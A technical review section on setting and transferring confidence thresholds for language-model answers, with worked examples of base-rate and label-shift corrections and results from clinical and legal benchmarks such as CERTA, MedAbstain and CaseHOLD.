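*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) applies Learn then Test to compressed models. Storing Qwen2.5-72B's numbers in 4 bits each instead of 16 cut the memory it needed from 146 to 43 gigabytes, but compression can change individual decisions. The paper's system, CERTA, uses the compressed model's decision when that model's logit margin is large enough and otherwise sends the case to the uncompressed model.

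The task was to accept or reject a piece of information extracted from a patient's record, such as a disease name or an answer to a question. Lazem and Teahan tested eleven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 2,500 decisions from 2,484 published patient summaries. They set thresholds on half of the decisions and tested them on the other half, keeping each patient's decisions in the same half. They wanted to avoid disagreements between the compressed and uncompressed versions of a model, so running both versions provided all the labels.

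The target was 5% disagreement with the uncompressed model among the decisions left to the compressed one, with 90% confidence, and 50 thresholds were tried. With one threshold per model, overall disagreement on the test half stayed below 5%, but the rate was higher for some kinds of decision. When the compressed OpenBioLLM-70B was left to decide and rejected an item, it disagreed with the uncompressed version 17.4% of the time. Rejections were only about 7% of its decisions, so they added little to the overall rate.

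Lazem and Teahan therefore set separate thresholds for "accept" and "reject" decisions. The table shows five of the models, with the share of each kind of decision that the compressed version kept:

| Model | Threshold, "accept" | "Accept" kept | Threshold, "reject" | "Reject" kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.34 | 97.4% | 0.12 | 100% |
| Med42-70B | 3.71 | 97.7% | 10.78 | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.62 | 72.3% | 0.25 | 100% |
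| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 1.42 | 35.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.38 | 98.7% | None passed | 0% |

The thresholds differ so much that a logit margin of 5 would be enough to keep any decision by Qwen but too small to keep a rejection by Med42 or an acceptance by Llama 3.3. Across all eleven models, the compressed versions kept between 79.8% and 98.9% of decisions.

For three models, no threshold passed the test for rejections, so every rejection had to go to the uncompressed version. With 50 thresholds and two kinds of decision, each test is allowed a 0.1/(2 × 50), or 0.1%, chance of a false pass. At that level, establishing a 5% upper bound on the disagreement rate takes at least 135 examples, even if none is a disagreement. OpenBioLLM-70B had 91 rejections in the calibration half and BioMistral-7B had 4, so neither could pass. MMed-Llama-3.1-70B had 145, but too many were disagreements,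 and its lowest upper bound was 8.4%.

Averaged over the models, the compressed and uncompressed versions disagreed on 2.9% of the decisions that the compressed version kept and on 45.3% of those it passed on. These figures probably come from using one threshold per model, since separate thresholds gave a mean disagreement of about 2% in another of the study's tests. The margin was clearly useful for identifying fragile decisions, although the two versions would still have agreed on more than half of the cases passed on.

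The figures in the table are estimates, because Lazem and Teahan chose the candidate thresholds and calculated the bounds on the same data. To get a formal guarantee, they repeated the analysis, choosing candidate thresholds on 250 decisions and calculating bounds on 996 others, one per patient. They also corrected for choosing between two compression methods. Most results changed little, but MMed-Llama-3-8B then had to pass on all of its rejections too.

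Even the formal version guarantees only agreement with the uncompressed model. If the compressed and uncompressed models both accept the same wrong disease name, this counts as a success under CERTA. No clinician judged the decisions, and Lazem and Teahan swapped in mismatched answers or categories to create the items that should be rejected.

They compared the models with human labels on a separate task, which was to find disease names in text. Compression changed the F1 score, which combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its findings that are right, by an average of 0.045 on each of two test sets. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B's score fell by 0.107 on one of them, although its compressed version had kept 96.9% of decisions in the main test. Agreement with the uncompressed model was only weakly related to accuracy on this task. A hospital that wanted a bound on clinical errors would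 need clinicians to label a sample of the accepted decisions.

### Signs of a badly set threshold

If a flag marks almost no answers, its threshold may be on the wrong scale. A threshold of 0.10 chosen for probability margins flags very few answers when applied to logit margins, which often exceed 5. It also flags few when a model answers after a chain of reasoning and nearly every probability margin is close to 1. But a low flagging rate can be legitimate. With one threshold per model, CERTA kept every decision from the compressed Qwen2.5-72B, because only 26 of 1,250 calibration decisions were disagreements and the upper bound was 3.5%.

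Errors concentrated in one class are harder to notice, as OpenBioLLM-70B's rejections show. The engineer can find them by calculating residual error separately for each class of answer the model gives, and for groups that matter in use, such as medical specialties. A class with a high error rate needs its own threshold. If the class has too few examples to set one, a reviewer needs to check every case in it.

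Residual error may also stop falling as the threshold rises. If it is 6% at 70% coverage and still 6% at 30%, the extra reviews cost money without making the accepted answers more reliable. The engineer should read the errors with the largest margins, since some may be mistakes in the answer key. Catching the model's real errors requires another source of evidence, such as a retrieved document.

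## What a change of base rate does to a threshold

When a threshold set on one collection of questions is applied to another, the base rate of errors is often different. A model might get 8% of its answers wrong in the source domain and 35% in the target domain. The same threshold then gives different results, even if the margin separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both.

### One flag at two error rates

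Suppose a threshold flags 70% of a model's wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 answers in each domain:

| | Source, 8% wrong | Target, 35% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 560 of 800 | 2,450 of 3,500 |
| Right answers flagged | 1,380 of 9,200 | 975 of 6,500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 29% | 72% |
| Coverage | 80.6% | 65.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 240 | 1,050 |
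| Residual error | 3.0% | 16.0% |

Reviewers in the target domain would find the flag much more useful, because 72% of the flagged answers they receive are wrong. But the unflagged answers, which they never see, are more than five times as likely to be wrong as before. A team that tracks only how often reviewers overturn flagged answers would conclude that the flag had improved.

The AUROC is the same in both domains, because it doesn't depend on how many answers are right or wrong. A team therefore can't use it to predict residual error in a new domain.

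The table assumes that the distribution of margins among right answers is the same in both domains, and that the distribution among wrong answers is also the same in both. The 70% and the 15% therefore stay fixed while the proportion of wrong answers changes.

### Correcting the odds of error

The same assumption gives a correction for individual answers. Let π be the error base rate. By Bayes' rule, for an answer with margin m,

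odds of error = [π / (1 − π)] × [p(m | wrong) / p(m | right)]

The second factor is how much more common that margin is among wrong answers than among right ones. Under the assumption, it is the same in both domains, so the move changes only the first factor. It multiplies the odds by

k = (0.35/0.65) / (0.08/0.92) ≈ 6.2

An answer with a 5% risk of error in the source domain has odds of error of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 6.2 gives 0.326, which is a risk of about 25% in the target domain. If a review costs a tenth as much as an accepted error, the system should accept this answer in the source domain and flag it in the target domain. In the target domain, it should accept only answers whose risk in the source domain would have been below 1.8%.

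An engineer who has fitted the logistic curve, log-odds of error = a − b × logit margin, can make the correction by adding ln k to a, which raises the threshold by (ln k)/b. With the earlier values of a = −0.4 and b = 0.5, the threshold rises from 3.6 to 7.2.

A higher threshold withholds more right answers and may still not restore the old residual error. At the original threshold, the system accepts 30% of wrong answers and 85% of right ones, a ratio of 0.353. Keeping residual error at 3.0% in the target domain requires a ratio 6.2 times smaller, or 0.057. Even if the new threshold withheld half of the right answers, it would have to withhold 97% of the wrong ones. If more than 3% of the wrong answers have margins as large as those of the most confident right answers, any threshold that meets this requirement must withhold more than half of the right answers.

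The correction requires the target domain's error base rate, which an engineer can estimate without labels if the assumption holds. The share of all answers flagged, F, is 0.15(1 − π) + 0.70π, so

π = (F − 0.15) / 0.55

If the threshold flags 34.25% of answers in the target domain, the estimated error rate is 35%. If it flags more than 70% or less than 15% of a large sample, the formula gives an impossible error rate, which shows that the assumption is false.

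### When one answer becomes rarer

A different correction applies when the right answer to a yes-or-no question becomes "yes" less often. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018) studied this kind of change, called label shift, in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*. Under label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the cases with a given label look the same as before. Influenza, for example, causes the same symptoms all year, but a patient with those symptoms is more likely to have it during flu season.

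With two labels, the log-odds of "yes" change by the difference between the new and old log-odds of its frequency. Suppose "yes" is right 50% of the time in the source domain and 10% of the time in the target domain. For an answer of "yes" with a calibrated logit margin of 1.5,

1.5 + ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 1.5 − 2.2 = −0.7

The probability of "yes" falls from 82% to 33%, so the better answer is now "no". By contrast, the correction to the odds of error changes only the estimated risk that the answer is wrong.

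The same shift makes "no" safer. A "no" with a margin of 1.5 ends up with a margin of 3.7. An engineer who wants to flag corrected margins below 1 must flag "yes" answers with original margins between 1.2 and 3.2. An original "yes" with a margin of 0.5 becomes a "no" with a margin of 1.7 and is not flagged. A symmetric threshold on the original margins would flag the wrong set of answers.

The overall error base rate can hide all of this. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the cases where the true answer is "yes" and on 80% of those where it is "no":

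| | "Yes" right 50% of the time | "Yes" right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all answers | 15% | 19% |
| Error rate when the model answers "yes" | 18% | 67% |
| Error rate when the model answers "no" | 11% | 1.4% |

The label shift multiplies the odds of error by nine for a "yes" and divides them by nine for a "no". An engineer who used only the change from 15% to 19% would multiply the odds by 1.3 for every answer, which is badly wrong for both. Applying this multiplier on top of the label correction would also be a mistake, because the label shift caused the rise from 15% to 19%.

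With more than two labels, the engineer multiplies each label's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the new frequencies are unknown, a method published by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker in 2002 estimates them from unlabelled target cases. It starts with the old frequencies, corrects every case's probabilities, and averages them to get new frequencies. It then repeats the correction and averaging until the frequencies stop changing.

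Shrikumar and colleagues use this method to decide which cases a classifier should withhold. They calibrate the probabilities, correct them for the new label frequencies, and then choose the cases. If the costs are the same, the cut-off on risk can stay the same, because the correction has already changed the risks. In tests with simulated label shifts, the correction tended to improve several existing abstention rules. One exception was a rule whose thresholds had been tuned for each class on validation data, because those thresholds may not suit the new frequencies.

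When a label is rare, the probability margin can be large even if the classifier has no information about a particular case. If one case in ten is positive, a calibrated classifier with no such information gives "positive" a probability of 0.1 and "negative" 0.9. The margin is 0.8, which passes most thresholds. Accepting the answer is fine if the goal is overall accuracy, since "negative" is right 90% of the time, but it is a poor rule for a screening programme, which has to find the positive cases.

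The label correction suits fixed categories such as "yes" and "no" or a list of diagnoses. On most multiple-choice exams, each option letter is right about equally often in every subject, so there is nothing to correct. The correction can also count the same evidence twice. If the prompt mentions flu season, a language model may already have raised the probability of influenza, and the correction would raise it again.

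### When the margins themselves change

Both corrections assume that part of the source domain carries over unchanged. If that part also changes, knowing the exact new base rate doesn't help.

Harder questions can produce more answers with small margins while the risk of error at each margin stays the same. Suppose 12.5% of answers in the source domain have small margins and half of these are wrong, while 2% of the answers with large margins are wrong. The base rate of errors is then 8%. If 68.75% of answers in the target domain have small margins and the risk in each group is unchanged, the base rate rises to 35%.

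A threshold between the two groups still gives a residual error of 2%, but coverage falls from 87.5% to 31.25%. The correct multiplier for the odds here is 1. Multiplying by 6.2 would raise the estimated risk of large-margin answers from 2% to 11%, and a system with a 10% cut-off would then needlessly withhold every answer.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The flag in the earlier example catches 70% of wrong answers, but it might catch only 40% in the target domain if the model is confident in more of its wrong answers there. If the flag still marks 15% of right answers and the error base rate is again 35%, then out of 10,000 answers the system accepts 2,100 wrong ones and 5,525 right ones. The residual error is 27.5%, compared with the 16.0% that the correction predicted.

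Estimating the base rate from the flags makes this worse. The threshold flags 1,400 wrong answers and 975 right ones, or 23.75% of the total, from which the formula gives an estimated error base rate of 16%. The team would then expect a residual error of about 6%, less than a quarter of the true figure, and could not detect the mistake from the unlabelled margins.

Changing the prompt can change margins even when the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge with an ordinary prompt, aiming for a residual error of at most 10%, and then used it with two other prompts. Residual error was 7.8% with a prompt in formal academic language, close to the original 7.3%, but 20.3% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Resetting the threshold on answers to the reasoning prompt lowered residual error to 6.7% but reduced coverage from 67.4%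 to 36.0%. The questions and their right answers were the same throughout, so label shift can't explain the failure.

Calibration temperatures carried over from clean to misspelled questions, but this is weak evidence that a threshold will carry over between domains, because a new domain can change the wording, difficulty, number of options and the model's knowledge of the subject all at once.

### Thresholds that were too strict or too loose

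Kamath, Jia and Liang studied this problem in question-answering systems in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They tested a model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, on a mix of SQuAD and five other datasets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. When its own probabilities determined when it abstained, it could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A separate classifier, trained to predict the model's errors, raised this to 56%. Training the classifier on examples from outside SQuAD helped, even when they came from a different dataset than the test questions. The model is much older and smaller than current ones, but later studies have had to deal with the same overconfidence.

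Salem and colleagues tested what happens when only the mix of easy and hard questions changes. They set a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC-Challenge questions, then applied it to a set in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B's residual error averaged 9.9%, just within the 10% limit, but exceeded the limit in 47% of 500 random splits of the data, compared with 11% without the shift.

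Part of the increase came from defining hard questions as those on which Qwen itself had low confidence, because the threshold is also applied to Qwen's confidence. When another model's confidence defined difficulty, Qwen exceeded the limit in 31% of splits, still almost three times the original rate. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced this to 2%.

The effect of a larger shift depends on its direction. When Salem and colleagues set the threshold on easy questions and applied it to hard ones, again using another model to define difficulty, Qwen's residual error was 23.3%. When they set the threshold on hard questions and applied it to easy ones, with difficulty defined by the model's own confidence, it accepted none of the easy questions. A threshold set on the easy questions accepted all of them, with a residual error of 0.8%.

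In the test between datasets, thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, a harder dataset with ten options per question, were applied to ARC-Challenge, an easier one with four. With these thresholds, Llama 3.1 8B answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B answered none. Llama answered 69.5% when its threshold was set on ARC.

Salem and colleagues attribute the two zeros to a larger shift in those models' scores. A simpler explanation is that both models got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and no useful threshold met the 10% limit there. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a working threshold would have transferred.

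Salem and colleagues' other pair of datasets has a similar problem. With thresholds set on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, the models answered no questions from TriviaQA. But they also answered none when the threshold was set on 500 labelled TriviaQA questions. Salem and colleagues conclude that thresholds can't be transferred between such datasets, but these results can't support that conclusion, because something other than the transfer must be preventing the models from answering.

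### The share of errors a threshold catches

The threshold test by Bakman and colleagues is easier to interpret. A change in the error base rate alone can't affect the share of wrong answers that a threshold catches, because that share is calculated only from wrong answers. If the share changes by more than sampling error, the scores of the wrong answers must be distributed differently in the new domain.

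The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of errors a threshold was meant to catch on TriviaQA and the share it did catch. Each column names the dataset used to set the threshold. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Score and model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability, Llama 3 8B | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
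| Average token log-probability, GPT-4o mini | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Entropy over meanings, Llama 3 8B | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Entropy over meanings, GPT-4o mini | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Model's judgement that its answer is true, Llama 3 8B | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Model's judgement that its answer is true, GPT-4o mini | 12.3 | 16.3 | 20.0 |

For Llama, a threshold on the average token log-probability missed its target by about three times as much when it came from another dataset. The scores of Llama's wrong answers had clearly changed, so the odds correction would not have been enough.

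For GPT-4o mini, the thresholds from other datasets did slightly better than the one from TriviaQA. Sampling error could explain this odd result. A threshold meant to catch a given share of the mistakes depends entirely on the mistakes in the sample, and an accurate model makes fewer of them in 500 trivia questions than on a harder dataset.

The choice of score mattered more here than it did within a single domain. Only four of the 19 scores, including entropy over meanings, stayed within 10 points of the target for every model and source dataset. A score from a small network trained on labelled answers missed the target by 28.9 points when GPT-4o mini's threshold came from mathematics problems. Bakman and colleagues didn't test the top-two margin. They also averaged the absolute gaps from the target, so a threshold that caught too many errors counts the same as one that caught too few.

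### Long answers

Two studies of long answers report that thresholds transferred fairly well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 4 Maverick write short biographies and texts about science and geography. They split each text into claims or sentences and scored each claim or sentence by how well ten other sampled responses supported it. They chose the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted claims that are right) and recall (the share of right claims that are accepted).

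A threshold from the other dataset reduced F1 by at most 0.028 on claims and 0.049 on sentences. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that a team can move a threshold to a new domain with little loss if it keeps the same score.

These losses look larger when compared with the results of using no threshold. If a share p of the claims is right, accepting every claim gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The first column of figures below applies this formula to the accuracy of all the claims or sentences. The other two columns give the support score's results on the half of the data held back for testing.

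| Test data | Accepting everything | Threshold from the same dataset | Threshold from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, biographies | 0.81 | 0.840 | 0.812 |
| Claims, science and geography | 0.85 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Sentences, biographies | 0.58 | 0.625 | 0.576 |
| Sentences, science and geography | 0.70 | 0.699 | 0.681 |

On biographies, choosing a threshold raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.04, and using the other dataset's threshold instead lost almost exactly that much. On science and geography, even the dataset's own threshold was no better than accepting everything. The error rates for claims were also close, at 31% and 27%, so the odds of error differed by a factor of only about 1.3. The test therefore shows little about moving a threshold between domains with very different error rates.

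*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) provides better evidence that thresholds can transfer. The paper's system makes a doubtful claim vaguer, rather than deleting it, until the model's stated confidence exceeds a threshold. For example, it might replace an exact date of birth with the year.

To set the threshold, the method finds the lowest confidence cut-off at which each labelled claim would end up correct, then sorts these cut-offs. For a target error of 10%, it uses the cut-off that is high enough for about 90% of the claims. The guarantee requires new claims to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, as in conformal risk control.

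Goren and colleagues set thresholds on LongFact, which has questions from 38 subject areas, and applied them to biographies from FactScore. Residual error roughly matched the targets, especially low ones, but the trade-off between error and retained detail was worse than on LongFact. The biographies were harder. A simpler system that deleted doubtful claims had a residual error, averaged over coverage, of 47% on FactScore and 26% on LongFact.

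Part of this success may come from the system's ability to make claims vaguer, which an ordinary flag can't do. Under a demanding threshold, claims become so vague that they are hard to get wrong in any domain. The results are also averages over five models, so one model may have exceeded its target while another stayed well below it. The score was the confidence that the models stated in words, so the result may not carry over to margins.

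### Comparing a flag across domains

The measure used to compare domains can depend on the base rate. For a flag, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The invented flag at the start of this section has a recall of 0.70 in both domains, but its F1 rises from 0.41 in the source domain to 0.71 in the target domain.

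*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compares six ways to detect false answers, reports F1, and tests transfer between domains whose error rates differ 37-fold. Error rates of 93% and 2.5% differ by about that factor. A flag that marks every answer, and so doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones, has an F1 of 0.96 at the higher rate and 0.05 at the lower. A high F1 after moving a threshold to a domain where 93% of answers are wrong would therefore not show that the threshold had transferred.

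Combining such domains inflates AUROC, as combining easy and hard questions does. If each domain supplies half of the answers, a score that identifies only the domain has an AUROC of 0.95 on the combined answers but 0.5 within each domain.

Cherif's benchmark is also small, with 50 questions per domain and 600 answers in total from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In a domain with 200 answers and an error rate of 2.5%, every result about errors would depend on five wrong answers. The best method had a combined AUROC of 0.688, and three of the six methods rated right answers as riskier than wrong ones. These results are a reason for caution about very small models and the choice of measure, but they are too uncertain to predict how a threshold will behave with a current model.

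### Labels from the target domain

A labelled sample from the target domain avoids having to choose between the corrections. Salem and colleagues measured how many labels Llama needed on ARC-Challenge to set a threshold with a 10% error limit:

| Labelled ARC questions | Coverage, ARC labels only | Coverage, ARC and MMLU-Pro labels together |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
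| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

With 25 labels, no threshold can pass, because meeting a 10% error limit requires at least 29 accepted answers, even if none is wrong. With 100 or more labels, adding the MMLU-Pro examples did more harm than good, because they greatly outnumbered the ARC examples and kept the threshold too strict.

A smaller sample can still show whether the odds correction is reasonable. Suppose an engineer labels 100 random answers in the target domain and finds 35 wrong. The 95% range for the error base rate is about 26% to 44%, so the multiplier k could be from 4 to 9. An answer with a 5% risk of error in the source domain could then have a 17% to 32% risk in the target domain.

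The engineer can also use the same 100 labels to test the assumption behind the correction. If the threshold still catches 70% of errors, it should flag about 25 of the 35 wrong answers. If it flags only 14, the wrong answers have larger margins than before, and the engineer needs to set a new threshold from target labels.

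## Moving a threshold between medicine and law

No one seems to have published a test that sets a margin threshold on medical questions and applies it unchanged to legal ones, or the reverse. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), a study of thresholds on models' stated confidence, describes transfer across datasets and domains as "unresolved". Separate studies of medicine and law can reveal what might go wrong, but not whether a medical threshold would work in law.

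The benchmark by Khanmohammadi and colleagues comes closest to a like-for-like comparison, because the same six reasoning models answered questions from both fields. The researchers trained their confidence methods on 10,000 questions, including 1,000 from a medical licensing exam and 1,000 on law, and tested them on questions that included 6,150 medical and 21,167 legal ones from other sources. Because training covered both fields, the benchmark doesn't test whether a method trained on one works on the other. The headline scores also average over six test sets, four of which are neither medical nor legal. One method, TLCC, uses only summary statistics of the token logits, the kind of information a margin contains. But it is a trained classifier that uses data from the whole chain of reasoning, not a threshold on the final answer's margin.

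*Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a family of decision models that, like JEV, return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The 4-billion-parameter version got 91.2% of medical questions and 77.2% of legal ones right, so its error base rates were 8.8% and 22.8%. If the fields differed only in these base rates, the odds of error at any given margin would be about 3.1 times as high in law, and a margin that meant a 5% risk of error in medicine would mean a 14% risk in law. The ratio could be very different for another model or another choice of questions.

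### Medical examinations

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose, without renormalising it.

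The stated confidence was nearly always high, typically between 90 and 100, and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the letter's probability. Entropy over the options did about as well as the letter's probability. Bentegeac and colleagues did not test the margin.

For each model, they then found the threshold with the largest difference between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted:

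| Model | Threshold on the letter's probability | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 79% | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 66% | 9.6% | 4% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 91% | 67% | 27% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 64% | 29% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 66% | 37% | 27% |

These thresholds don't account for the base rate of errors or the harm a mistake would do, so with some of them, more than a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong. GPT-4o's threshold of 100% is rounded, so the useful distinctions are all between 99.5% and 100%. The logit margin spreads these answers out. With two candidates, top probabilities of 99.5% and 99.99% correspond to logit margins of 5.3 and 9.2.

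The score could become less informative even within medicine. On a licensing exam from mainland China, the AUROC of the answer letter's probability was 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini, compared with 0.73 and 0.71 on the US exam. A new threshold would not have restored the lost information. Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models, all now old, and suggest that these two small ones had seen too little Chinese text in training.

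Newer models also differ in their error rates at the same probability threshold. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), 13 decision models answered the same set of about 1,270 questions. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate was 1.7% for JEV and 12.8% for Solar Decide Flash. JEV's mean probability in that group was 98.2%, almost equal to its accuracy of 98.3%. But on the three other medical benchmarks used in *Jev in Medicine* (2026), JEV's mean probability exceeded its accuracy by 5.8 to 13.6 percentage points.

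Miscalibration can even change direction between types of document. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) reports that models extracting facts from medical documents were underconfident on official drug labels and overconfident on radiology reports. A threshold set on the drug labels would therefore accept too many errors on the radiology reports.

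Error rates differ more between specialties within medicine than they did between medicine and law in *Chinese Decision*. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven clinical specialties. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on 7.5% of questions in clinical psychology, 25% in infectious diseases and 66% in speech-language pathology. No model got more than 35% right in speech-language pathology, where guessing among the four options would get 25%. Testoni and Calixto found that calibration and the ability to rank errors also depended on the specialty and the type of question. "Medicine" is therefore too broad a source domain for a threshold, and an engineer needs to record which specialties and tasks the labelled examples came from.

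### Medical questions with something missing

Patients rarely give all the relevant information at once, and a careful system should notice when it doesn't have enough to answer. To test this, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a benchmark called MedAbstain from US medical licensing questions and a private set of clinical questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini delete the details needed to reach the right answer. Each question had four versions, with or without these details and with or without an option to abstain.

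The researchers measured uncertainty by listing every option whose probability passed a cut-off, chosen so that about 90% of the lists would contain the right answer. A longer list meant more uncertainty. Deleting essential details lengthened the lists much less than adding an option to abstain did. The abstain option may have lengthened them partly because it was one more option to list. The small effect of the deletions is more worrying for a margin flag, because the margin is calculated from the same option probabilities. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning barely changed how often models abstained, and Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode on.

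Human annotators judged a sample of the questions with deleted details and considered abstention right in 77.6% of cases. The models abstained in only 13.2% of the cases where annotators thought they should. When the models abstained, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time. Machcha and colleagues conclude that models rarely abstain without need, but abstaining at random would have been right 77.6% of the time. These percentages fit a sample of 49 cases with seven abstentions, five of them right. Seven abstentions would be too few to tell whether the models chose better or worse than chance.

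A question can also be complete but lack a correct option. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested this with diagnostic case descriptions. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the options, a threshold of 0.90 on the top probability would still have accepted a forced answer in six of nine model conditions.

### Legal citations with the right answer removed

A similar problem arises in law when a lawyer asks which case supports an argument and none of the candidates does. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case but omits its holding, the statement of what that case decided. The model has to pick the holding from five options.

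Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and replaced the right holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 items with a similar one from another case. Ten models took the test, four of them decision models. The table shows the results for six:

| Model | Accuracy on the original five options | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
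| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |

The first three are decision models. Accuracy on the original task poorly predicted how often a model would pick a holding when no option was right. Pplx-decider and Gemini were almost equally accurate on the original task, but pplx-decider picked a wrong holding much more often when no option was right.

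The probability that a decision model gave to "none" ranked items without a correct holding above the others with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. A user can set a threshold on this probability, but the margin alone doesn't reveal it. Suppose a model gives a holding 0.50 and "none" 0.40 on one item, and gives two holdings 0.50 and 0.40 on another. The margin is 0.10 on both items, but "none" has a probability of 0.40 on the first and at most 0.10 on the second, so an engineer who logs only the margin can't tell them apart.

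Residual error depends as much on how often the right authority is missing as on the model. In Demir's test, the right authority was missing from 31% of items, and about 24% of the holdings that Gemini picked were wrong. If it were missing from 5% of items and Gemini behaved the same way on each type of item, about 12% would be wrong. Nobody knows how often it is missing in real legal research, and the rate probably varies between users.

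In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. It picked a holding in 60% of the items that had no correct one, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items. Withholding every answer with a stated confidence below 90% still reduced these wrong picks to about the same level as a decision model's veto did.

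Stated confidence was therefore useful at the right threshold, but Demir points out that finding that threshold requires labelled data. The scores were so close together that a slightly lower threshold might have caught few wrong answers. In Bentegeac and colleagues' medical test, the best thresholds on stated confidence ranged from 85% to 98% between models, so we have no reason to expect 90% to work elsewhere.

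Requiring a second model to agree reduced wrong citations, possibly with fewer added reviews than a stricter threshold on one model. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, but reviews of items that did have a right holding rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### Reworded legal questions

The meaning of a contract often depends on how ordinary people would understand a word, and some US judges have asked language models for help with this. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes. More than 1,300 people had already judged whether the policy covered the loss, with about 30 judgements per dispute.

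The researchers asked each question in nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and others asked whether the loss was *not* covered or whether the model disagreed with a statement. They converted every reply into "covered" or "not covered". A model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Double negatives are hard for people too, but even without the four most disruptive wordings, a model's verdicts all matched only 33% of the time. GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same verdict under at least eight wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes.

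Purushothama and colleagues used a signed probability margin, the probability of "covered" minus that of "not covered". With the plain yes-or-no wording, GPT-4's signed margin accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people considered a loss covered. A threshold of −0.25, rather than 0, best separated the losses most people considered covered from those most considered not covered. If GPT-4 answered "not covered" by a margin of 0.20, most people would probably have said "covered". For one OLMo 2 model, the best threshold was −0.63. A flag that uses only the size of the margin misses this bias towards "not covered".

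Even with the adjusted cut-off, which the researchers had fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of disputes, while always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged the house. The policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 favoured "covered" by a margin of 0.85, large enough to pass most thresholds, but only 17% of people agreed.

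The models are old, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with little post-training, so current assistants may answer more consistently. Purushothama and colleagues also cite a study by Jonathan Choi, who used a language model to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found large changes in the answers.

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) reports much more stable results on a different task, in which people and models predicted a hidden negotiated term in a real contract from the rest of the contract. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88% of the time. Different models and prompts kept giving the same answers. But the models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal and only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. A threshold set mostly on normal contracts could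 therefore be much too loose for unusual ones, which may be more likely to reach a court.

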